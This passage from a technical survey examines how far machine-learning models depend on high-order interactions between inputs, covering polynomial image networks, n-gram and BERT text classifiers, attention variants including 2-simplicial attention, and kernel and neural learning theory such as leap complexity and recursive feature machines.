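However, even a strict polynomial can have a very high order. MONet's largest ImageNet network has 32 blocks of degree four, which allow a total degree of 4^32, or about 1.8 × 10^19. A polynomial of high enough degree can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, including the function an ordinary network computes. When a polynomial network matches an ordinary network's accuracy, the match therefore shows that activation functions are unnecessary, but not that terms with only a few inputs are enough.

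### Limiting the degree by limiting depth

A better test of low order uses few enough product layers to keep the total degree small. Chrysos and colleagues came closest to this in 2023, when they trained R-PolyNets with two to ten blocks, each of degree two. The second column gives the degree that the products alone would allow.

| Blocks | Degree from products | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
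|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 88.0% | 67.1% |
| 4 | 16 | 92.4% | 73.2% |
| 6 | 64 | 93.1% | 73.8% |
| 8 | 256 | 94.5% | 76.9% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 95.0% | 77.5% |

A degree of four gives fairly good results, and raising it to 16 brings about three fifths of the remaining gain on both data sets. Bietti's kernel with two quadratic layers, which also limits each term to about four colour values, reached 82.2% on CIFAR-10. Learned features may account for much of the difference between 82.2% and 88.0%, though the two methods also process the images differently before the first product.

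The two-block R-PolyNet has an error rate of 12.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.0% for the ten-block one, but it is unclear how much of that difference comes from the lower degree. A network with fewer blocks also has fewer processing steps and less opportunity to combine distant parts of the image. Ordinary networks also lose accuracy when they are very shallow, even though their activation functions allow interactions of any order. Bietti's ordinary two-layer network, for example, reached only about 83% accuracy. Even the two-block R-PolyNet is not truly limited to degree four, because it uses normalization and takes a maximum over regions.

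Cheng and colleagues varied the depth of MONet on a 100-class subset of ImageNet:

| Blocks | Degree from products | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.0 million | 44.3% |
| 3 | 64 | 6.4 million | 70.6% |
| 6 | 4,096 | 11.5 million | 78.3% |
| 12 | 17 million | 21.7 million | 80.0% |
| 16 | 4.3 billion | 28.5 million | 82.9% |

The last two rows show that depth helps for reasons other than degree. With 12 blocks, the degree is already over a hundred times the number of colour values in an image, so it no longer rules out any interaction, yet four more blocks raised accuracy by 2.9 points. Widening the layers also helps without changing the degree. When Cheng and colleagues made the layers of a 16-block network four times as wide, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 82.9%.

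The low score with one block is also hard to interpret. MONet shifts features only between neighbouring patches, so a single block cannot combine distant parts of the image. Some of the increase from 44.3% to 70.6% must come from combining patches that are farther apart and from having more parameters.

Other experiments raised the degree without adding blocks, and the gains were small or negative. In the original Π-nets, blocks of degree three to five did worse than blocks of degree two. *Augmenting Deep Classifiers with Polynomial Neural Networks* (Chrysos, Georgopoulos and colleagues, 2021) reports CIFAR-100 accuracies of 76.5%, 76.6% and 77.1% for blocks of degree two, three and four in networks that kept their activation functions. The number of parameters rose from 8 million to 28 million as the degree increased. A wider network with blocks of degree two and 19 million parameters reached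 77.3%, so the extra parameters could explain the whole gain. All these networks already had a high total degree, so they are a poor guide to the accuracy cost of a low limit on degree.

A cleaner experiment would keep the number of blocks fixed and vary how many of them contain a product. Removing the product from six blocks of an eight-block Π-net leaves z + Cz in each, which is only a weighted sum. With batch normalization, and with averages instead of maximums over regions, the total degree would be exactly four, compared with 256 for the full network. Both networks would have the same number of weights and the same reach across the image, so comparing them would give a much better estimate of how much accuracy the high-order terms add. Trying the two remaining products in different positions would also help, since a product near the input multiplies colours or edges, while a product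 near the output multiplies features that summarise large parts of the image.

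## Text models that limit how many words interact

The simplest text classifiers cap the interaction order. A bag-of-words classifier multiplies the count of each word by a learned weight and adds up the results on the log-odds scale, so it has order one in words. A bigram model also has a weight for each pair of adjacent words. An n-gram model has a weight for each sequence of n neighbouring words, so its terms can represent any function of those n words. Transformers have no such cap, and comparing them with these older models gives some idea of how many words a model must consider together to do a task well.

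### Order and distance

N-gram models limit both how many words a term can involve and how far apart those words can be. A model can have one limit without the other. A model with a term for every pair of words in a document has order two and no limit on distance. Sliding-window attention limits only distance. Each position in a transformer layer can use only the most recent words, but all the words in that window can interact.

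Negation shows where each restriction fails. Suppose that a film review should score −2 for "bad" and +1 for "not bad", and that "not", "only" and "very" are neutral without "bad". The models below give "bad" a weight of −2, and the two pairwise models add 3 when "not" appears with "bad".

| Phrase | Correct score | Single words | Pairs at any distance | Adjacent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
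| not bad | +1 | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| not only bad | −2 | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| not very bad | +1 | −2 | +1 | −2 |

Giving "not" a positive weight would fix "not bad" but would also raise the score of "not good". A model that uses pairs of words at any distance gets "not only bad" wrong, because that phrase requires a term for all three words. A model that uses only adjacent pairs gets it right because "only" happens to separate "not" from "bad", but it gets "not very bad" wrong because "very" separates them too.

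If all eight combinations of "not", "only" and "bad" were equally common, main effects would account for 54% of the variance in the correct scores, pair effects for 34% and the triple effect for 11%. Most of these combinations are rare in real reviews, so ignoring the pair and triple effects probably causes less error on average.

### Topics, sentiment and inference

Single words are often enough to identify a topic. *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) reports that a bag-of-words model assigned 89.6% of news sentences to the correct topic out of four. The same kind of model correctly classified only 77.8% of film reviews as positive or negative, a task where guessing would get about half right. A word like "striker" suggests sport whatever surrounds it, but "funny" can be praise or a complaint depending on the words around it.

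*Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2022) compared capped models with BERT, a pretrained transformer from 2018, on four data sets. The paper's own model, Aug-GAM, passes each n-gram through BERT, adds up the resulting vectors and applies a linear classifier to the total. Because BERT processes each n-gram separately, no term can involve more than n words. The table shows accuracy.

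| Model | Financial news | Rotten Tomatoes reviews | SST2 reviews | Emotion in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of n-grams | 85.0% | 75.0% | 82.8% | 89.0% |
| BERT on single words, added up | 86.4% | 76.8% | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Aug-GAM, n-grams added up | 92.8% | 81.6% | 86.9% | 89.5% |
| BERT on the whole text | 98.0% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

Moving from single words to n-grams closed between 36% and 55% of the gap to BERT, which reads the whole text. Aug-GAM still made 3.6 times as many errors as BERT on financial news, and about 1.5 times as many or slightly more on the other three data sets. The gap would probably be wider if a current language model replaced BERT in the comparison.

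The ordinary bag of n-grams did much worse than Aug-GAM on three of the data sets, mostly because of limited data. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹² different trigrams, and 91% of the trigrams in the financial training set occur only once. Aug-GAM can give a sensible weight to a phrase it has never seen, because BERT represents similar phrases similarly. As Singh and colleagues lengthened the n-grams, Aug-GAM improved while the older methods levelled off or got worse. Comparing BERT with a simple n-gram model would therefore have overstated the accuracy lost by limiting how many words interact.

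The words that n-grams miss seem to matter for only a minority of texts. When Singh and colleagues used Aug-GAM for the half of the texts where it was most confident and BERT for the rest, average accuracy was only about half a percentage point lower than with BERT alone. This fits the argument that high-order terms determine the predictions in hard cases.

Transformers also usually come first in broader comparisons. *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* (2022) found that transformers generally did best on five data sets, ahead of bag-of-words methods. But Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Classifier*, found that linear models using word counts were competitive on many data sets, and warned that careless use of transformers sometimes gives poor results.

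Inference between sentences is a harder case for additive models. Suppose the first sentence is "Ann's only pet is a dog" or "a cat", and the second is "Ann's pet is a dog" or "a cat". The second follows from the first only if the animals match, which is XOR, so adding up evidence from single words gives no information. If the second sentence can also contain "not", the answer becomes the parity of three inputs, and pairs of words give no information either. Longer n-grams don't help unless they span both sentences.

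Real inference data are less balanced than this, so simple models can use some clues. Still, the example may help explain the high sensitivity Hahn found on the GLUE tasks, several of which compare two sentences.

### Predicting the next word

An n-gram language model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it. Researchers usually compare language models by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average log-loss. A perplexity of 38 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 38 equally likely words. *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) describes how recurrent networks, which carry information forward from all earlier words, generally reached lower perplexity than neural networks restricted to n-grams.

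*Infini-gram* (2024) revived the counting approach with 5 trillion tokens of text. Its model has no fixed n. It searches its data for long stretches of the preceding text, and matching a stretch of twenty tokens depends on all twenty jointly. The model predicts the next token correctly 47% of the time, and combining it with neural language models greatly reduces their perplexity, but because it uses such long matches, these results are not evidence that low-order interactions are enough.

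In *Deconstructing Attention*, Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) trained language models of about 500 million parameters on up to 15 billion tokens, varying only how information passes between positions. One version has a real cap on how many words interact, because no information passes between positions and the model predicts each token only from the one before it. It is a neural bigram model, with order one in the context. In another version, attention mixes positions with weights that are the same for every text. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from its broad context.

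| How positions exchange information | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | Average on seven understanding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 993.5 | 0.0% | 40.0% |
| Fixed weights, derived from random numbers | 84.8 | 1.3% | 48.0% |
| Standard attention in half of the layers | 45.8 | 20.8% | 48.7% |
| Standard attention in every layer | 38.1 | 22.9% | 51.9% |

Random guessing would average 39.9% on the understanding tasks, so the bigram model learned almost nothing useful for them. On WikiText, it gave the correct word a probability about 26 times lower on average than the standard model did.

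This gap is an upper estimate of the accuracy lost by limiting interactions to order one, because the bigram model is also limited to one token of context. A model that added up evidence from every earlier token would still be order one but would use much more information.

The fixed-weight model's results suggest that access to more tokens matters a great deal. The model achieved three quarters of the standard model's improvement in log-loss over the bigram model, even though its attention computes only weighted sums, which create no interactions. However, its feed-forward layers do create interactions, and the model does not limit their order. The model's very low score on LAMBADA also suggests that choosing which earlier words to use matters when the answer depends on a specific one.

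### Why attention is pairwise but not of order two

People call attention pairwise because each of its scores compares two positions. A layer computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v for every position. The output at position i is

oᵢ = Σⱼ exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(qᵢ · kⱼ)

apart from a scaling constant inside the exponentials. Each term in the numerator involves only positions i and j, so the numerator has order two in the layer's inputs. The denominator adds up contributions from every position, and dividing by it makes all of them interact.

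For example, suppose the current word has an exponentiated score of 1 with itself and a value of 0. "Bad" has a score of 1 and a value of −1, and two neutral words each have a score of 2 and a value of 0. With "bad" alone, the output is −1/2. Adding either neutral word raises it by 1/4, to −1/4. If the neutral words did not interact, adding both would raise the output to 0, but the actual output is −1/6. The difference is a three-way interaction among "bad" and the two neutral words, even though each score compares at most two positions.

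Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove that this division even prevents a one-layer transformer from matching a bag-of-words model. If a text consists of one repeated word, attention averages identical values and gives the same output however many times the word appears, whereas an additive model must add the word's weight for each repetition. The proof omits the positional information that real transformers receive, but they also found the mismatch in experiments with practical models.

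Stacking layers raises the order further. After one layer, the vector at "bad" may contain information about "not" and "only", so a single comparison in the next layer can involve all three words and others.

### The case for comparing three positions at once

Some researchers nevertheless think pairwise scores are a handicap. In *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023) studied two tasks on a list of N whole numbers. In the pair task, the model must mark each number that adds up with one other number in the list to a multiple of M. In the triple task, it must mark each number that adds up with two others to a multiple of M. With M = 10, the list 3, 5, 2 has a matching triple but no matching pair.

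One small attention unit solves the pair task. It can make the score for xᵢ and xⱼ proportional to the cosine of 2π(xᵢ + xⱼ)/M, which is largest exactly when the sum is a multiple of M. For the triple task, Sanford and colleagues prove that a single layer fails on long lists if

m · p · H ≤ cN / log log N

where m is the number of dimensions per head, p the number of bits per number, H the number of heads and c a constant.

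In the proof, two people each hold part of the list. Attention's output is a ratio of sums over positions, so one person can send their share of each sum in a short message. But determining whether their parts contain a match can require a message about as long as the list. If a layer with small m, p and H solved the triple task, the short message would be enough, which is impossible. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) proves a similar limit in another way.

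The theorem covers only one layer, and real models have dozens. Sanford and colleagues only conjecture that deeper transformers also need to grow with the list, and they show that two layers can solve the restricted version of the task used in their proof. The limit is also loose at practical sizes. They cite a context of 2,048 tokens and 128 dimensions per head for GPT-3, so at 16 bits per number, m times p for a single head already equals the context length.

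They also doubt that the triple task matters much for text, writing that it "likely is not necessary for language modeling". A model linking a subject, verb and object can use grammar and word order to join two of them first and then add the third.

*Poly-attention* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) considers questions that require combining two facts, such as which country Sam lives in, given that Sam lives in Toronto and Toronto is in Canada. To answer every question of this kind, one layer of standard attention needs nearly as many heads as there are facts. The paper proposes a layer that can answer them with one head. This layer scores three positions using only pairwise comparisons, adding one between the first and second positions to one between the second and third. Its running time grows with the square of the text's length, as for standard attention.

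### Results for 2-simplicial attention

A more direct approach is 2-simplicial attention, which Wallbridge, Clift and colleagues, in *Logic and the 2-Simplicial Transformer*, introduced for logical reasoning. It gives every position a second key k′ and a second value v′, and scores positions i, j and m together:

score = Σₗ qᵢₗ kⱼₗ k′ₘₗ

The output is a weighted average of the element-wise products of vⱼ and v′ₘ. Because the number of scores grows with the cube of the text's length, Roy, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Simplex*, let each position use only the latest 512 tokens for one key and the latest 32 for the other. They used this attention in every fourth layer of large language models and compared them with standard transformers of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens. The table shows the change in log-loss on tests of mathematics (GSM8K), general knowledge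 (MMLU and MMLU-Pro) and programming (MBPP). Negative numbers mean 2-simplicial attention did better.

| Active parameters | GSM8K | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | +0.79% | +0.19% | −0.01% | +0.88% |
| 2 billion | −1.51% | −1.19% | −0.71% | −1.0% |
| 3.5 billion | −2.27% | −1.06% | −2.15% | −0.45% |

Roy and colleagues conclude that loss falls faster with model size under 2-simplicial attention, with exponents 7% to 20% higher. Each exponent comes from only three model sizes, and the advantage on MMLU and MBPP shrank between the last two sizes. They also wrongly describe Sanford's result as a proof about models with many layers.

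The comparison does not hold computation equal. By the paper's formulas, a 2-simplicial layer uses as much computation as a standard attention layer when the context is about 48,000 tokens, and six times as much when it is 8,192. A standard transformer given the extra computation might also have improved by 1% or 2%.

Later work has not settled this. PyTorch's *Fast 2-Simplicial Attention* describes code that runs the forward pass up to 1.74 times as fast as the original, but reports no new results on accuracy. Das, Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Linearized 2-Simplicial Attention*, approximate the three-way scores so that computation grows with the square of the length of the sequence. Replacing the six standard attention layers in a 24-layer model with this version lowered its validation loss from 2.35 to 2.32 with the same training tokens and nearly the same number of parameters. They trained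 each model once, at one size, and the new layers use far more computation for each pair of positions.

*Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) reports that, in shallow models given equal computation, a method that stores information about every pair of positions beats standard attention at the artificial task of matching triples. There seems to be no equal-computation test of this kind for language modelling.

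Even a gain at equal computation would not prove that three-way scores help, because 2-simplicial attention also multiplies values together. Das and colleagues show that if the weight for a pair of earlier positions is a product of two separate weights, the output equals the product of two ordinary attention outputs. An easy control would therefore be to train a model that multiplies the outputs of ordinary heads and measure how much of the gain remains.

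Despite its name, triadic linear attention compares only two positions in each score. It multiplies three vectors, but two of them are keys from the same position. *Triadic Linear Attention* (Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues, 2026) reports lower perplexity and better recall with almost no extra parameters, but this gain comes from a larger memory.

### What a real test would need

It is unclear whether anyone has trained a competitive language model with a true cap on how many tokens can interact. The bigram model of Xue and colleagues has such a cap but is far from competitive, and three-way attention adds interactions to models that already have no cap.

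A proper test would compute the score of each possible next token as a sum of terms, each depending on at most one, two or three earlier tokens and their positions. The network inside each term could have any depth, but no information could pass between terms, and no normalization could use the whole context. The model could still convert the final scores into probabilities, as a capped classifier does, because this step only transforms the output.

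The main obstacle is the number of terms, since a context of 2,048 tokens contains about 2.1 million pairs and 1.4 billion triples. The shortcut from factorization machines would avoid listing them, but it restricts the form of each term, so a poor result might reflect that restriction instead of the limit on how many words interact. To help distinguish these causes, researchers could compare each limited model with an unrestricted one that uses the same data and computation, and vary interaction order and distance separately.

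The choice of tokens would also matter. If a tokenizer splits a rare word into three pieces, recognising that word takes a third-order term, and recognising "not" followed by the word takes a fourth-order one. Running the test with whole words and again with smaller pieces would show how much of the apparent need for high-order terms comes from splitting words.

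## What kernel methods and neural networks can learn from limited data

The accuracy gap between two trained models depends on the task and on what each model could learn from the available data. On the product of six inputs, for instance, the gap was small only because MJBoost could not learn the target either. Theorists have worked out how much data several kinds of learner need for such targets. The most precise results are for kernel methods, because training one only requires solving a set of linear equations.

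### How a kernel method learns

Like Bietti's image classifiers, any kernel method adds up a new case's similarities to the training cases, with a learned weight on each. Kernel ridge regression, the standard version, finds the weights α by solving

(H + λI) α = y

where H is the table of similarities between the training cases, y lists their outcomes, I is the identity matrix and λ is a number that limits how closely the model fits noise. Suppose two houses sold for $300,000 and $200,000. Each has a similarity of 1 to itself, and their similarity to each other is 0.5. With λ = 0, the weights in thousands are about 267 and 67, since 267 + 0.5 × 67 is 300 and 0.5 × 267 + 67 is 200. If a new house has similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to these two, its predicted price is about $253,000.

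If a neural network is extremely wide, its weights may barely move from their random starting values during training. The network then only changes how it combines the features it started with, and its predictions match those of a kernel method.

### The limit on polynomial degree

In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) proved how much kernel methods can learn when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. They assume the kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs, so rotating all the data leaves its values unchanged. Given more than d^k cases but fewer than d^(k+1), with some margin at both ends, kernel ridge regression learns the part of the target with polynomial degree k or less. The rest of the target's variance remains as error, and no other method using such a kernel can do better.

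With d = 100 and 100,000 cases, the kernel's limit is degree two, because 100,000 lies between 100² = 10,000 and 100³ = 1,000,000. Each training case adds one adjustable weight. The resulting 100,000 weights are enough to cover the 100 independent linear functions and 5,049 quadratic ones on the sphere, but not the 171,600 cubic ones. The kernel treats all directions alike, so it must cover every cubic function even if the target contains only one.

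The cut-off is not sharp at this size, because by the same count 100,000 cases could capture up to 58% of a cubic target's variance on average. At d = 1,000, with a sample equally far between the two powers of d, the limit is 19%, and it keeps falling as d grows.

The theorem limits degree, which is different from interaction order. The target x₁³ − 3x₁ has order one because it depends on a single input, but its degree is three. Subtracting 3x₁ removes almost all of its linear part, so a rotation-invariant kernel needs about d³ cases to learn it. Ghorbani and colleagues simulated a sum of such curves, one for each of 30 or 50 inputs. A network restricted to small changes around its starting weights did no better than always predicting the average, while a network whose hidden units each used a single input had a much lower error.

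A GAM starts with this advantage because it fits one curve per column. On such a target, the accuracy gap would be negative, meaning that a model of order one would beat a learner with no cap on interaction order.

Real data rarely vary equally in every direction. Ghorbani and colleagues expected that the number of directions in which the data mainly vary might matter more than the number of columns. If 100 columns mostly vary along 20 directions, 100,000 cases lie between 20³ and 20⁴, which would allow degree three.

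### Learning features one input at a time

An ordinary neural network can exceed the degree limit because training also changes its features. Suppose the target is a single hidden unit, a nonlinear curve applied to one unknown weighted sum of the inputs. Ghorbani and colleagues cite a proof that gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce the error, learns this target from about d log d cases, or about 460 at d = 100, ignoring a constant factor. Unless the curve is a polynomial, a rotation-invariant kernel can't bring the error close to zero with a number of cases that grows only as a fixed power of d.

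Whether a network finds the right features depends on the target. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two targets whose inputs are independent and equally likely to be −1 or +1:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃  and  x₁x₂x₃

Both functions have order three, and any kernel method needs at least on the order of d³ training examples to learn either. However, they differ greatly in how hard they are for a neural network to learn.

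With the longer target, x₁ is correlated with the outcome by itself, so the weights on x₁ receive a strong training signal from the start. Once the hidden units depend on x₁, the term x₁x₂ produces a strong signal for x₂, and x₃ follows in the same way. With x₁x₂x₃ alone, the parity of three inputs, no single input is correlated with the outcome. The signal for the weight on x₁ is proportional to the product of the starting weights on x₂ and x₃, which are each about 1/√d, so the signal is about 1/d. Random variation between cases is around 1, so the signal stands out only after roughly d² cases.

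A target has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each one adds at most one new input. Abbe and colleagues proved that, for a certain kind of wide two-layer network, this property is necessary for learning from a number of cases proportional to d. It is also sufficient, apart from exceptional choices of the terms' coefficients.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended the idea to all targets with a few relevant inputs. A target's leap complexity is the largest number of new inputs that any term adds, when the terms are in the order that makes this number smallest. For example, x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ has a leap of four, because its terms add one, two and four new inputs. A network that uses each training case once needs about d^(L−1) cases to learn a target with leap L, and never fewer than about d, where d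 is the total number of inputs.

The table applies these formulas to d = 100. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so its values are useful mainly for comparing rows and columns.

| Target | Order | Leap | Cases for a kernel | Cases for a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 1 | 1 million | 100 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 3 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 1 | 100 million | 100 |
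| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 2 | 100 million | 100 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 4 | 100 million | 1 million |

One experiment in the 2023 paper used a target with d = 100 inputs and four terms. The first term involved only the first input, and the others involved the first five, the first nine and the first fourteen. A network with 300 hidden units learned the terms in that order, in roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps. Its error stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time it learned another term. The target has order fourteen, so the kernel formula puts the number of cases needed at 100¹⁴, or 10²⁸.

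The general formula for networks is still a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of it for certain nested products of normally distributed inputs. Their proof covers two-layer networks trained one layer at a time, with an extra step that keeps the weights from growing too large. It also requires the number of relevant inputs to stay fixed as d grows.

Many real interactions probably have small leaps, because inputs are rarely balanced around zero. The earlier product of three inputs has a leap of one whenever their mean is not zero, because it then also contains main effects. This imbalance lets a pairwise model explain much of the target, and it also helps a network learn the rest.

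### The information exponent

The inputs that matter may also be unknown weighted sums instead of columns. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, studied problems with a single unknown direction. Let m be the correlation between the model's current direction and the true one. A random starting direction has an m of about 1/√d, or 0.1 at d = 100. Near m = 0, the expected loss behaves like

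constant − c · mᵏ

where c is positive and k is the information exponent. With k = 1, the slope is the same everywhere near the start. With k = 3, the slope at m = 0.1 is only 0.03c, so progress is very slow at first.

A model that uses each case once needs about d cases for k = 1, d log d for k = 2 and d^(k−1) for larger k, up to logarithmic factors. At d = 100, that is about 100 cases for k = 1, 460 for k = 2 and 10,000 for k = 3. The proof assumes that the expected loss depends only on m and falls steadily as m rises above zero, and that the noise in each training step stays within certain limits.

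When k is two or more, the model uses nearly all of the data to find a direction noticeably correlated with the true one. It then needs only about d more cases to get close to the true direction. The learning curve can therefore stay flat through most of training, and a researcher who stops too early would see no evidence that there was anything to learn.

The information exponent again depends on more than interaction order. If z is a normally distributed weighted sum of the columns, the curve z³ − 3z has an information exponent of three. A GAM can easily learn the same curve when z is a single column, because it doesn't have to find the weights.

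### Using the same cases more cleverly

Some methods can learn from smaller samples than these. Suppose the outcome is y = z³ − 3z, where z is an unknown weighted sum of 100 normally distributed inputs. Since z³ − 3z − 2 equals (z − 2)(z + 1)², y is above 2 exactly when z is above 2. We can therefore estimate the weights by averaging the inputs of only the cases with y > 2. Out of 10,000 cases, about 230 would qualify, and their average would have a correlation of about 0.96 with the true weights. A rotation-invariant kernel would need about a million cases to learn the same function.

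Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025) generalized this idea in *The Generative Leap*. Their exponent k* is the smallest that any transformation of the outcome can produce. When there are several hidden directions, its definition also allows the method to find some first and use them to find the others. They give an efficient method that needs about d^(k*/2) cases, or about d if k* is below two, and show that a broad class of efficient methods cannot do better. They also cite work showing that, for a single direction, the number of cases needed by networks that use the same cases repeatedly depends on this smaller exponent instead of the information exponent.

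For many targets, k* is at most two. This holds for almost all common models with a few hidden directions, according to *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025). Even learning the product z₁z₂z₃ of three normally distributed inputs, a pure third-order interaction, takes only about d cases. Very large positive or negative outcomes tend to occur when all three inputs are far from zero, which helps a method identify those inputs.

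Transforming the outcome doesn't help with parity. The sign of z₁z₂z₃ has only two possible values, so any transformation of it is equivalent to a linear one. The exponent stays at three, so an efficient method of this class needs about d^1.5 cases. For the sign of a product of ten inputs at d = 100, it would need about 10 billion cases.

### Kernels with local patches

A kernel method can also reach higher degrees if its similarity formula reflects the structure of the data. Misiakiewicz and Mei (2022) studied this in *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods*, using simple one-dimensional images in which each of d pixels is independently −1 or +1. Convolution compares patches of q neighbouring pixels instead of whole images. Pooling averages over neighbouring positions, so a pattern counts in much the same way if it moves a little.

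Suppose the target applies the same third-degree polynomial to every patch and adds up the results. The table gives the approximate number of images each kernel needs when d = 100 and q = 10.

| Kernel | Formula for degree three | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole images | d³ | 1,000,000 |
| Whole images, pooling over all positions | d² | 10,000 |
| Patches | dq² | 10,000 |
| Patches, pooling over 5 positions | dq²/5 | 2,000 |
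| Patches, pooling over all positions | q² | 100 |

The kernel with patches and full pooling needs 10,000 times fewer images than the whole-image kernel, without learning any features. But the patch kernels can learn only sums of functions of individual patches, so they have order one in patches. If the target combines distant patches, more images will not remove the resulting error. In Bietti's experiments on CIFAR-10, combining pairs of patches raised accuracy by six points, which suggests that this restriction matters for photographs.

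CIFAR-10 also shows that real images are far from the evenly spread inputs of the degree theorem. Each image has 3,072 colour values. There are only 50,000 training images, far fewer than 3,072², or 9.4 million, so a rotation-invariant kernel would learn only linear effects if the theorem applied directly. Misiakiewicz and Mei report that convolutional kernels reached 87% to 90% accuracy, compared with 79.6% for the best earlier method that extracted features without using labels.

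In 2022, the best convolutional networks reached 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best kernels made about ten times as many errors. Neither type of model limits interaction order, so a gap this large can arise without such a limit. The comparison does not isolate the effect of feature learning, because the networks also differ from the kernels in depth and design, and record CIFAR-10 results often rely on pretraining with additional images.

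### Recursive feature machines

Recursive feature machines, which Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues introduced in 2022, add feature learning to a kernel method. They measure the distance between two cases as

√((x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′))

where M is a table of weights for the inputs and their combinations. At first M treats all inputs alike. After fitting the kernel model, the method calculates the gradient g at every training case, which is how fast the prediction changes with each input. It then replaces M with the average of ggᵀ and fits the model again, usually several times.

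If the first model has learned 3x₁ and ignores x₂, the gradient is (3, 0) everywhere. The new M has a 9 for x₁ and zeros elsewhere, so two cases that differ only in x₂ now count as identical. If the target depends on one weighted sum of the inputs, distance under M comes to depend mainly on that sum, and the problem becomes nearly one-dimensional. In principle this also helps with staircase targets, because giving more weight to x₁ should make x₁x₂ easier to learn in the next round. But the first fit has to contain some signal, because the gradients of pure noise do not show which inputs matter.

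xRFM, a version of the recursive feature machine for tables, uses a tree to divide large data sets and trains a separate machine on each part. It appears in the TabArena standings that Cheng and colleagues list for October 2026. All three models below are tuned and ensembled, and lower improvability is better.

| Model | Elo, classification | Elo, regression | Improvability, classification | Improvability, regression |
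|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 1,302 | 1,150 | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| xRFM | 1,322 | 1,495 | 21.3% | 9.7% |
| LightGBM | 1,416 | 1,515 | 19.3% | 10.6% |

On regression, xRFM performs about as well as LightGBM, and the EBM's error is roughly 6% to 8% higher than xRFM's. The EBM therefore trails both boosted trees and a learner that works very differently from them. On classification, xRFM and the EBM perform almost equally well.

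The extra accuracy in regression need not come from complicated interactions. Because M can mix columns, xRFM can easily learn a smooth curve in a weighted sum of them, which has order one along its own direction but can have a high order in the original columns. The leaderboard also has no ordinary kernel regression with a fixed similarity formula, so we can't tell from it how much the learned features contribute. Tuning matters a great deal too, since xRFM's regression rating is only 1,161 with default settings.

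### Telling low order from too little data

A small accuracy gap between the restricted and unrestricted models is good evidence that a task is low-order only if the unrestricted model could have learned the higher-order terms from the same data. Krishnamoorthy's task built from parities of three inputs is the extreme case because no model learned it.

Pure parities are probably rare in real tables. Inputs are usually unbalanced, and the columns people choose to record tend to have effects of their own, so a high-order interaction often comes with main effects or pair effects that help a network or boosted trees find it. Small accuracy gaps are therefore more informative than the theory's worst cases suggest, particularly on large data sets. However, the theorems do not establish how often real interactions have small leaps, and even a small leap does not help if noise hides the effect.

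Even training both models on growing samples of the same table would not settle the question. If the gap between them stays near zero, there may be nothing more to learn from the table, or the model may still be on one of the long plateaus that precede learning.

Researchers could check for this by adding a pure three-way effect between three columns of an existing table, one that accounts for, say, 1% of the target's variance, and training both models again. If the unrestricted model learns the effect, the original small gap suggests that the table contains few natural effects of that size and kind. If it does not, the small gap is little evidence about whether the table contains such effects. Repeating the test with main effects added for the same three columns would show whether lower-order terms make the interaction easier to learn, as the staircase results predict.
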